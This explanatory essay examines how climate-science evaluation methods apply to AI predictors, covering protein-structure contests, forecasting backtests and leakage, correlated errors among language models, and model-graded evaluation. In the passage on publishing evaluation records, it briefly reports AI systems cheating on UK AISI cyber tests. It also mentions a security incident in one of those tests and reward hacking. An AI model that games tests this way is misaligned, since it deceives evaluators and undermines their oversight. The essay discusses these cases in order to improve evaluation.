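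A storyline is a physically consistent account of how a plausible event or climate could unfold, with no probability attached. In 2017 Giuseppe Zappa and Theodore Shepherd sorted projections of European winters by how strongly the air high above the tropics warms and how the winds around the Arctic stratosphere change, two features on which models disagree. Some combinations dry the Mediterranean much more than others. An average over all the models would show a moderate drying that few of them project. The replay of Storm Bernd in a warmer world is a storyline about a single event. The city could use one to find out whether its hospital would lose power, but not whether the wall is worth the money. The people who write storylines also choose which ones to tell, and a vivid one can seem more likely than it is.

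| Form | What it needs | Main risk | Where it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Several models | Readers take it for the full uncertainty | Regional rainfall and other results on which models differ for unknown reasons |
| Probability | Models plus a tested way to correct them | False precision | Weather forecasts and, with an allowance for shared error, global temperature |
| Storylines | A physical explanation of each outcome | The authors' choice shapes the message | Testing plans against rare or poorly understood events |

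Scientists can report the rainfall each model shows when its simulated world has warmed by 2 degrees, rather than in 2080, and give a separate probability for when that warming will happen. The Carbon Brief article recommends this because it keeps the hot models usable. They reach 2 degrees too early, but their rainfall at that point may be as good as any other model's. The method is less reliable where the speed of warming or the location of air pollution also affects the result.

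Disagreement within an AI weather ensemble can be stated as probabilities, because forecasters can compare the ensemble with outcomes every day and correct it. AI climate models don't yet support even a useful range for a much warmer world, because several AIMIP results contradict known physics.

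## Do the methods work for AI predictors in other sciences?

A climate scientist may wait decades to find out whether a projection was right. Biologists usually learn a protein's shape within months of asking AI models to predict it, and forecasts of political or economic events can be checked after anywhere from days to years. Researchers also ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to predict the results of experiments. Those results are often already published, and the main problem is keeping them out of the training data.

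### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, called its structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a structure can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to compute it from the protein's amino acid sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that are about to publish a structure tell the organisers, who release only the sequence. Participants submit predicted structures, and assessors compare these with the measured one once it is available.

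This design avoids most of the problems with hindcasts. Participants can train on every structure published up to the day they submit, because the answers aren't public yet. CASP also has many fairly independent cases. In the 2024 round, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, 110 research groups made more than 128,000 submissions, and assessors scored them on 101 targets from 56 experimental groups.

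AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020. The 2024 results for other kinds of target were much more uneven. The table draws on *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* and the organisers' own description of the field (CASP, 2026).

| Target | How AI methods did |
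|---|---|
| Single proteins | Found the right overall fold every time, with some errors in irregular parts and in shape changes caused by a partner |
| Several proteins bound together | The best groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
| Antibodies and other immune proteins bound to their targets | A major area of failure |
| Proteins bound to drug-like molecules | Often less accurate than experiments, especially without similar known structures |
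| RNA and DNA | Usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly without a known relative |

CASP's organisers think these results suggest a plateau after the jumps of 2020 and 2022. They chose the targets for the 2026 round mainly from areas where AI methods had failed. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their structures. The account comes from the supercomputing centre itself, and the rankings it gives don't show whether anyone now predicts immune complexes accurately.

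CASP scores predicted structures against laboratory measurements, whereas AIMIP scored its models against ERA5, the dataset they had all trained on. The difference is smaller than it once was, because structural biologists now often use a predicted structure as a first guess when they interpret X-ray data. Some of the prediction's errors could remain in the measured structure, much as a physics-based model's errors remain in a reanalysis such as ERA5.

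CASP's assessors cannot compete in the category they judge, and participants may not contact them directly with questions. Neither AIMIP nor WP-MIP had such a rule. CASP does have ties to the field it judges. Its advisory board includes John Jumper of Google DeepMind. The company also agreed in 2025 to fund CASP for about a year, according to a report from the news site STAT that the forum user boboviz (2025) reposted. Outsiders can recompute the scores because the structures and predictions become public.

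The most useful idea for climate science may be how CASP picks difficult targets. It looks for proteins without close relatives of known structure, so the results show how accuracy changes as a target gets less like the training data. AIMIP's tests went straight from the climate of recent decades to seas 2 and 4 degrees warmer.

CASP also separates sources of error, as WP-MIP does with its two sets of starting conditions. In the first stage, participants don't know how many copies of each protein a complex contains. The organisers later reveal the number and supply thousands of ready-made structures, so that groups without much computing power can compete at selecting good ones. Selection was a weakness in 2024. The groups that produced the best structures led by much less when assessors counted only each group's top-ranked structure.

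### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes BrainBench, a test of whether language models can predict findings in neuroscience. Each question pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result. The 15 language models tested picked the real abstract 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for 171 human experts and 50 percent for guessing.

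The researchers didn't ask the models which version was right. They measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th one after processing those before it. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the real abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173. The difference between the two, here 0.714, measures the model's confidence, and the models were more often right when the difference was large.

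A model could also find the real abstract unsurprising because that abstract was in its training data. To check this, the BrainBench team compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. A memorised text, such as the Gettysburg Address, is much more predictable to the model than its compressibility would suggest. The abstracts did not show this pattern. This rules out word-for-word memorisation fairly well, but a model could still have picked up the result from different wording, because neuroscientists often present a finding at a conference or post a draft long before a journal publishes it.

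A second check tested whether the models were merely detecting altered abstracts because they read oddly. When the models saw only the passage containing the result, their accuracy fell sharply, so they must have used the background and methods. It is less clear how they used them. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* trained models on scientific text written backwards, and these did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. This suggests that success depends on statistical patterns in the literature and does not require human-like understanding. Such patterns can still support good predictions, as AI weather models show, but they are likely to fail when a result breaks the pattern, which is when a prediction would be most valuable.

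In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict 476 effects measured in 70 social science survey experiments, such as how much a message changed people's opinion of a policy. GPT-4 simulated the answers of a representative sample of Americans who had seen the message and of a sample who hadn't. The predicted effect was the difference between the two averages. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, it was 0.90.

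That is better protection against leakage than BrainBench has. But a correlation is unaffected by scale, and GPT-4 generally overestimated the size of the effects. A researcher could correct this using past studies, as forecasters do with a biased weather model. The 476 effects also come from only 70 experiments, so the number of independent cases is much closer to 70.

In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried a harder task, predicting which of two ideas in AI research would score better on standard benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and let it look up papers. On 1,585 later pairs, from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training cutoff, this system was right 77 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3, then one of the leading models, did not have the extra training and did no better than guessing. On a subset about language processing, the trained system got 64 percent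 and a group of 25 experts got 49 percent. The system also got 64 percent on unpublished ideas, which is a fairer guide to how it would do on new research.

The general-purpose models of late 2026 are far more capable, and a December test, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave them a task close to CASP's. AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, had to predict protein structures within a fixed time. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, which limits their use to a laboratory deciding which experiment to run.

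### How backtests of event forecasts leak

Developers often use a backtest, the equivalent of a hindcast, to measure how well a language model forecasts events. They ask the model to forecast events from the standpoint of a past date, when the outcomes are now known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how those outcomes can leak into the test.

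One way a test can give away answers is through its choice of questions. Suppose somebody in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can use the question because she has died. A forecaster who doesn't know of her death but knows that the test takes place in 2025 can still work out the answer, because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10 percent in another were trivial for a similar reason. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers they could have confirmed by the time of the test, whatever those answers turned out to be.

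Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time by exploiting such shortcuts.

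Search engines are another source of leaks. Many forecasting systems look up news, and testers limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. But websites edit pages without changing the date. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 puts the city's Institute of Virology near the top, although few people outside the field had heard of it before the pandemic. Archives of dated news and older ranking methods reduce both problems, but they usually give worse search results.

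The training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data supposedly end, is uncertain too. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the meeting's correct date. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. The release date is a safer limit, because a model whose weights stay fixed can't contain information from after its release.

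Testers often look for leakage by comparing scores on questions from before and after a model's training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, where leakage was impossible. Four still did significantly better on the older questions. Training data are legitimately more informative about the period just after they end than about later months, and this produces the same pattern as leakage.

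They also worked out how much a small leak can distort a score. Let $P_0$ be the probability an honest forecaster would give and $Y$ the outcome, 1 or 0. If leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome, the forecast becomes

$$P = (1-w)P_0 + wY$$

and its Brier score becomes

$$(P-Y)^2 = (1-w)^2(P_0-Y)^2$$

Suppose a model would forecast an event at 40 percent without leaked information, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 percent, the score falls to 0.09. Knowing the outcome would reduce the score to 0, so the partial leak provides three quarters of the possible improvement.

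Measuring leakage requires a reference from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie suggest using a similar model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Suppose the tested model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.15 and 0.17. The older model can't have seen any of the answers, so its rise of 0.02 has other causes, and the remaining 0.04 of the tested model's 0.06 rise is due to leakage. This assumes that the other causes affect both models equally, which testers can only partly check.

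### Live forecasting and the human experts

As with hurricanes, the surest protection is to record forecasts before the outcome is known. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when participants submit their forecasts. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them.

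In late 2026, the best AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with its team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. In four tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the AI team scored between −8.9 and −20.0. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 tournament can determine which team is slightly better, but the large gap of 2025 has closed.

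The choice of score again affects how large the gap looks. In the spring, the professionals beat the AI team on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but the averages were close because the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. Averaging also has limits in Wilson's figures. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the ten best, because the weaker systems added more error than they cancelled.

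Results from ForecastBench are similar, but its human baseline is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A year or so earlier, superforecasters were clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with systems answering new questions.

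Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals. The company also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

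A forecaster who copies the market price will score well without adding anything, so the price is the natural baseline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with that baseline. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of forecasters tested. The result supports parity between AI and humans on these questions, but it also shows that the questions leave little room to demonstrate skill beyond the market's.

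Paleka and colleagues also point out that a leaderboard's prize for first place can reward gambling, even with a proper score, which rewards honest probabilities on average. If every question in a contest depends on who wins an election with even odds, an honest forecaster says 50 percent throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain gets either 0 or 1, for a worse average of 0.5, but has an even chance of finishing first. Testing on several separate periods makes a lucky gamble harder to repeat.

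These contests provide little evidence about the kind of question that climate projections answer. A conditional forecast states what would happen if a particular party won the next election, just as a climate projection states what would happen under a given forcing. Nobody can score the forecast if the party loses, and even if it wins, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts among the open problems.

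### Could a model rediscover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a hindcast of a scientific discovery. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes this "Einstein Test" as a way to assess whether an AI has human-level abilities in all areas. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the training data stop in 1901 and the model has to produce the results Einstein published in 1905. Neither test would work on an ordinary language model, because its training data contain many explanations of relativity.

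Success would show that a model can get from the written record to a new theory without having seen the theory. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can't do this because, although they can find patterns and prove theorems, they lack a way to invent a theory's starting assumptions when data are scarce. That argument is untested, and a date-limited model could test it. The choice of date matters because by 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on those papers would already have part of the step that Zahavy considers out of reach.

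The result of the test should include a number that nobody knew in 1911. The slow turning of Mercury's orbit won't do, because astronomers had measured the unexplained part, 43 arcseconds per century, long before. A model could adjust its theory until it fitted. Starlight is better. Einstein's 1911 paper predicted a deflection of 0.83 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun. General relativity gives

$$\delta = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75 \text{ arcseconds}$$

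where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. Astronomers first measured it in 1919.

Leaks are hard to prevent even in old books. A scanned edition may have a modern preface or the wrong date, and a filter that removes every mention of Einstein would miss a footnote that gives the idea without the name. The prompt can give away as much as the data. Asking a model to explain Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity reveals that gravity is the problem, which most astronomers did not believe at the time. A fairer test would include puzzles of the period with ordinary solutions. For instance, the Moon also strayed slightly from its predicted path, but the cause turned out to be irregularities in the Earth's rotation, so a model that proposed a new theory of gravity for both puzzles would be guessing.

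The person who reads the output can also contribute to the discovery. If a model writes a thousand theories and a physicist who knows relativity picks the right one, the physicist has done the selecting, the step the protein-folding agents were so bad at. So the model should have to choose its best theory itself.

Attempts so far have been small. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text from before 1900. Given experimental findings from the period, the model once concluded that light must consist of separate pieces, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Its failure to go further is weak evidence that larger models would also fail. Hla's choice of which findings to show the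 model also gave it a hint.

Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1930, can't take the Einstein Test because its data include relativity, but later discoveries could be used to test it instead. besthub.dev's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* describes two practical obstacles. Models trained on raw scans of old books reached only about 30 percent of the quality of those trained on hand-typed text, and cleaning up the scans raised this to about 70 percent. Talkie's developers also used two modern Claude models to teach it to answer questions, one to converse with it and the other to grade its replies. They acknowledge the risk that a modern grader may prefer answers that agree with modern knowledge.

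Even a clean success at finding relativity would be only one case, which people chose because the theory turned out to be right. If developers tried many designs until one found relativity, the result would also no longer be an independent test of that design.

### Which methods are already in use

| Predictions | Methods from climate science or close equivalents already in use | What is missing |
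|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | A common experiment, open results, separate tests for different sources of error, checks of stated accuracy | Routine measurement of how far methods built on AlphaFold share errors |
| Experimental results | Held-out studies, comparison with experts, checks for memorised text | A regular common experiment with an independent organiser |
| Events | Live forecasts, proper scores, market prices as a baseline | Tests of conditional and long-range forecasts, and on ForecastBench an up-to-date human baseline |
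| Past discoveries | A cutoff date | A common protocol, several independent cases, and puzzles with ordinary solutions for comparison |

Shared errors matter for protein prediction because most groups in CASP's 2024 round built on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3. If ten of them predict the same shape for an antibody, a biologist has far fewer than ten independent predictions. Researchers could calculate error correlations from CASP's archive of predictions and measured structures, as they can for weather from the WP-MIP archive.

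The gap for experimental results would be fairly easy to close. Some journals already review a study's design and agree to publish it before the researchers collect data. An organiser could collect predictions at that point from models, experts and a simple baseline, such as the average effect in earlier studies, and score them when the results came in. These journals would also publish studies that found no effect, which rarely appear in the literature that language models learn from.

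## What carries over to evaluating general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do many kinds of work, from tax advice to programming. Nobody can test them on everything, so evaluators give them a few hundred or a few thousand tasks and infer how they will do on the rest. That inference resembles the step from a hindcast to a projection, and several methods from climate science help with it. In the table, "tested" means somebody has tried the method on general-purpose models and published the results.

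| Method | Does it carry over? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Yes, but they show only part of the uncertainty | Tested |
| Common experiments | Yes, if the rules cover the whole test set-up | Tested in a few joint exercises |
| Trust tied to a stated use | Yes | Proposed, with little evidence yet on whether it improves decisions |
| Open outputs | Partly, because published questions can end up in training data | In use for some tests |
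| Measured independence | Yes, with the same formula | Tested |
| Tests outside the training range | Poorly, because outsiders don't know the range | Only rough substitutes tested |

### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because the program that runs it usually picks each word partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team at Google wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and put each question to 18 models six times.

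If a model answers a question correctly $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

$$P_4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model makes one mistake in six answers, $P_4$ is 5/15, or one third. A group's score is the product of its four values of $P_4$, so a model needs 16 correct answers in a row to pass. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their group scores averaged 86 percent.

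If mistakes were random, the drop would be much larger. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Asking again hardly ever helped the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on a single try 97.8 percent of the time and on at least one of four tries 97.9 percent of the time.

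A weather ensemble is useful because its spread indicates uncertainty. Repeated answers from a language model do this only when they differ. If all six are wrong in the same way, the user sees agreement, as with an ensemble that has too little spread. Asking similar questions exposes some of these errors, much as slightly varying the starting state does in a weather ensemble. A good weather ensemble should spread because the atmosphere is sensitive to small changes, but changing the colour of mugs doesn't make them harder to count, so inconsistent results on such questions are errors.

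The team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86 percent isn't a success rate for everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People were right 91 percent of the time on the original question in each group, and all four people who tried that question got it right in only 86 of the 136 groups. They did not try the variants or repeat their answers.

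### One system, three scores

Repeating a test leaves the test unchanged. Besides choosing the questions, an evaluator has to choose the test set-up, which consists of the instructions, the time limit, the tools the model may use, and who or what marks the answers.

Here is an invented example. One system takes the same test under three reasonable set-ups and scores 62, 70 and 54. Each score is the average of five runs, and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of each score is therefore

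$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.9$$

while the standard deviation between set-ups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(62-62)^2+(70-62)^2+(54-62)^2}{3-1}} = 8$$

An evaluator who knew only one of the set-ups would report an error bar of less than a point. Using 500 runs would shrink the error bar to 0.09 but would not reduce the 8-point spread between set-ups. Under the method Hawkins and Sutton used to split the variance in climate projections, the choice of set-up accounts for about 94 percent of the variance here. If these three set-ups were a random sample of all reasonable ones, the 95 percent interval for the average over all of them would be 62 ± 20.

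This is much like structural uncertainty, because competent evaluators would choose different set-ups. But some of the 8 points may reflect different test conditions rather than uncertainty. If one set-up allows a minute per question and another allows an hour, a user who knows how long the system will have needs only the score for that time limit. The time limit is then a condition to state with the score, like the forcing in a climate projection. Variation due to the exact wording of the instructions does count as uncertainty, because nobody has a good reason to prefer one version over another.

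Comparing systems under different set-ups can rank them wrongly, even if an easier set-up helps them all equally. Suppose a rival scores 3 points lower under every set-up, with 59, 67 and 51. A common experiment would rank the two systems correctly whichever set-up it used. Without one, the rival's developer could publish the 67 next to the other system's 62, making the rival appear to be ahead.

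But real models don't all gain equally. Kelly and colleagues ran most models at two or more settings for how much they reason before answering. The table gives group scores.

| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 68% |

GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Neon at the highest effort setting but clearly loses at low effort. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 reasoning tokens and Gemini 4 Neon used 787, although companies count these tokens differently. Requiring every model to run at low effort would therefore not create equal conditions.

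The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found a similar effect for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the usual limit on computing changed both the agents' measured abilities and how fast the best ones appeared to improve. A common experiment should therefore set a fixed computing limit, or preferably more than one.

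### Joint testing by governments

Joint testing by public institutes is the nearest thing general-purpose AI has to an intercomparison project. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network founded in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network had completed three joint exercises by July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes one that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third, which tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

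The participants in the network's exercises are evaluators whose main aim is to improve the tests, whereas CMIP's participants run their own models. The evaluators resemble laboratories that measure the same sample to check whether their instruments agree, which is the right way to study the 8 points in the invented example. But the network has no compulsory core like CMIP's DECK.

In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to keep evaluations comparable, including the settings used to produce answers and the criteria for scoring them. Rules for comparability are the part of CMIP's rulebook that general-purpose AI evaluation most needs, but evaluators are not required to follow this guidance.

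Public institutes don't sell the models they test, which makes them more independent than the organisers of AIMIP or WP-MIP, but they have other interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, writes that its AI centre will advocate for American interests in the network's discussions. That centre and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was behind the leading American models on cyberattack and cyberdefence tasks. The result may well be right, but it would be more persuasive if a third country had repeated the test.

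France's institute has published advice alongside the guidance that is close to Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose. It recommends that evaluators first settle which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. The results of Kelly and colleagues show why this matters. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon had a group score of 98 percent on arithmetic and symbol puzzles and 70 percent on reading pictures. At low effort, its puzzle score fell to 55 percent, while its picture score barely changed. Whether Gemini 4 Carbon is reliable therefore depends on the task and the effort setting, so a claim about its reliability has to specify both.

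### How much can evaluators publish?

Evaluators of general-purpose AI need an open archive at least as much as climate scientists do, because a score may not show how a system achieved it. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, and readers could not tell from the scores alone which successes were genuine.

If evaluators publish their questions, the next model may be trained on them, a problem that climate science hardly faces. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private, so outsiders can inspect a sample but cannot recompute the main results. Publishing some material can also be dangerous, so Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible except for details that could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer.

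A possible compromise is to give different groups different levels of access. When UK AISI investigated a security incident in one of its own tests, a few researchers at AISI and at Anthropic, the model's developer, read the full records. A larger group read versions with sensitive details removed, and an outside evaluator, METR, received access for an independent review. This worked for one investigation, but nobody has tried it for a permanent archive covering many developers.

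### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Nobody appears to have proposed a full copy of CMIP for general-purpose AI, but researchers already measure how independent language models are of one another, often with the formula for the effective number of models. This takes few resources because some leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two such leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the other, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same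 company made more similar mistakes, as one would expect from the family trees of climate models. More surprisingly, pairs of accurate models from different companies also made more similar mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the team needed a measure that allows for this. The simplest version is

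$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would match on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82 percent, of questions. If they actually match on 91 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to separate different wrong answers and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option.

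Newer studies measure how much shared errors weaken a panel of models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A cross-check gave nearly the same number. For it, Kohli cites a 1999 paper on climate data by Bretherton, who later designed AIMIP. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost always have been right.

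Those nine were mostly older models, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for six leading ones, which were worth 1.9 independent models. Errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker one with downloadable weights. Adding weaker models therefore provided more independent evidence, although it did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

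A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent of questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

Some questions may be hard for everyone, which could explain part of these correlations. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, and at least two thirds of the panel's shortfall remained on every dataset. This adjustment may miss some of the difficulty, because Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggle with different kinds of question. The cause hardly matters to someone who relies on a panel, though, since nine models that find the same questions hard will still fail together.

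A faulty answer key is a more troublesome explanation for shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which built a family tree of 37 language models from their shared errors, found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. Either the models share a misconception or the key is wrong, and comparing the models can't show which. A wrong key raises every correlation between the models' errors, as an error in ERA5 would for climate models.

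### Using one model to grade another

Shared errors matter most when one language model marks another's work, which is now common because people are slow and expensive. Suppose that a judge model has no answer key and accepts an answer if it matches its own. The accuracy it reports for another model is then

$$R + aW$$

where $R$ is the share of questions that both get right, $W$ is the share that both get wrong, and $a$ is how often their wrong answers match.

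In an invented example, a judge model marks an answer right when it matches its own. The judge is right on 80 percent of questions and a weaker model on 60 percent. Both are right on 55 percent and both are wrong on 15 percent. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, the judge also marks 9 percent of the answers right by mistake, and gives the weaker model a score of 64 percent. If the weaker model is a close relative of the judge and their wrong answers match 90 percent of the time, the score rises to 68.5 percent. A better model is right on 90 percent of questions, with both right on 77 percent and both wrong on 7 percent. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, the judge gives it only about 81 percent, because it marks the better model wrong on the 13 percent of questions that only that model gets right.

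Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. But the Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 41 percent to the Llama model's 51 percent.

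Using a judge from another company therefore isn't enough. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and tested model against answers known to be right. Giving the judge the correct answers also helps a great deal, because it then only has to compare the model's answers with them. Kelly and colleagues did this with a Gemini model as the judge. A Claude model reviewed the answers marked wrong and questioned only 3 percent of them. That review did not cover answers marked right, so it could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

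Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove a mistake that they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that such a mistake shifts the panel's average without making the judges disagree.

### What evaluators have to do without

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the conservation laws used to check climate models. A climate scientist can reject negative rainfall without knowing how much rain fell, but no such rule covers legal advice. Checking for logical consistency is a partial substitute. If a model gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of not happening, at least one number is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines such checks, which can expose errors that several models share, but not errors that are consistent with one another. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a computer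 can check every step of a proof.

Many tasks also lack an agreed record of the truth. Rain gauges and satellites can reveal some of the errors in ERA5, but Kohli's standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. When people split 55 to 45, a model that sides with the minority counts as wrong, and several models that do so count as sharing an error. For essays or advice, evaluators may have to report a range of human opinions instead of a single correct answer.

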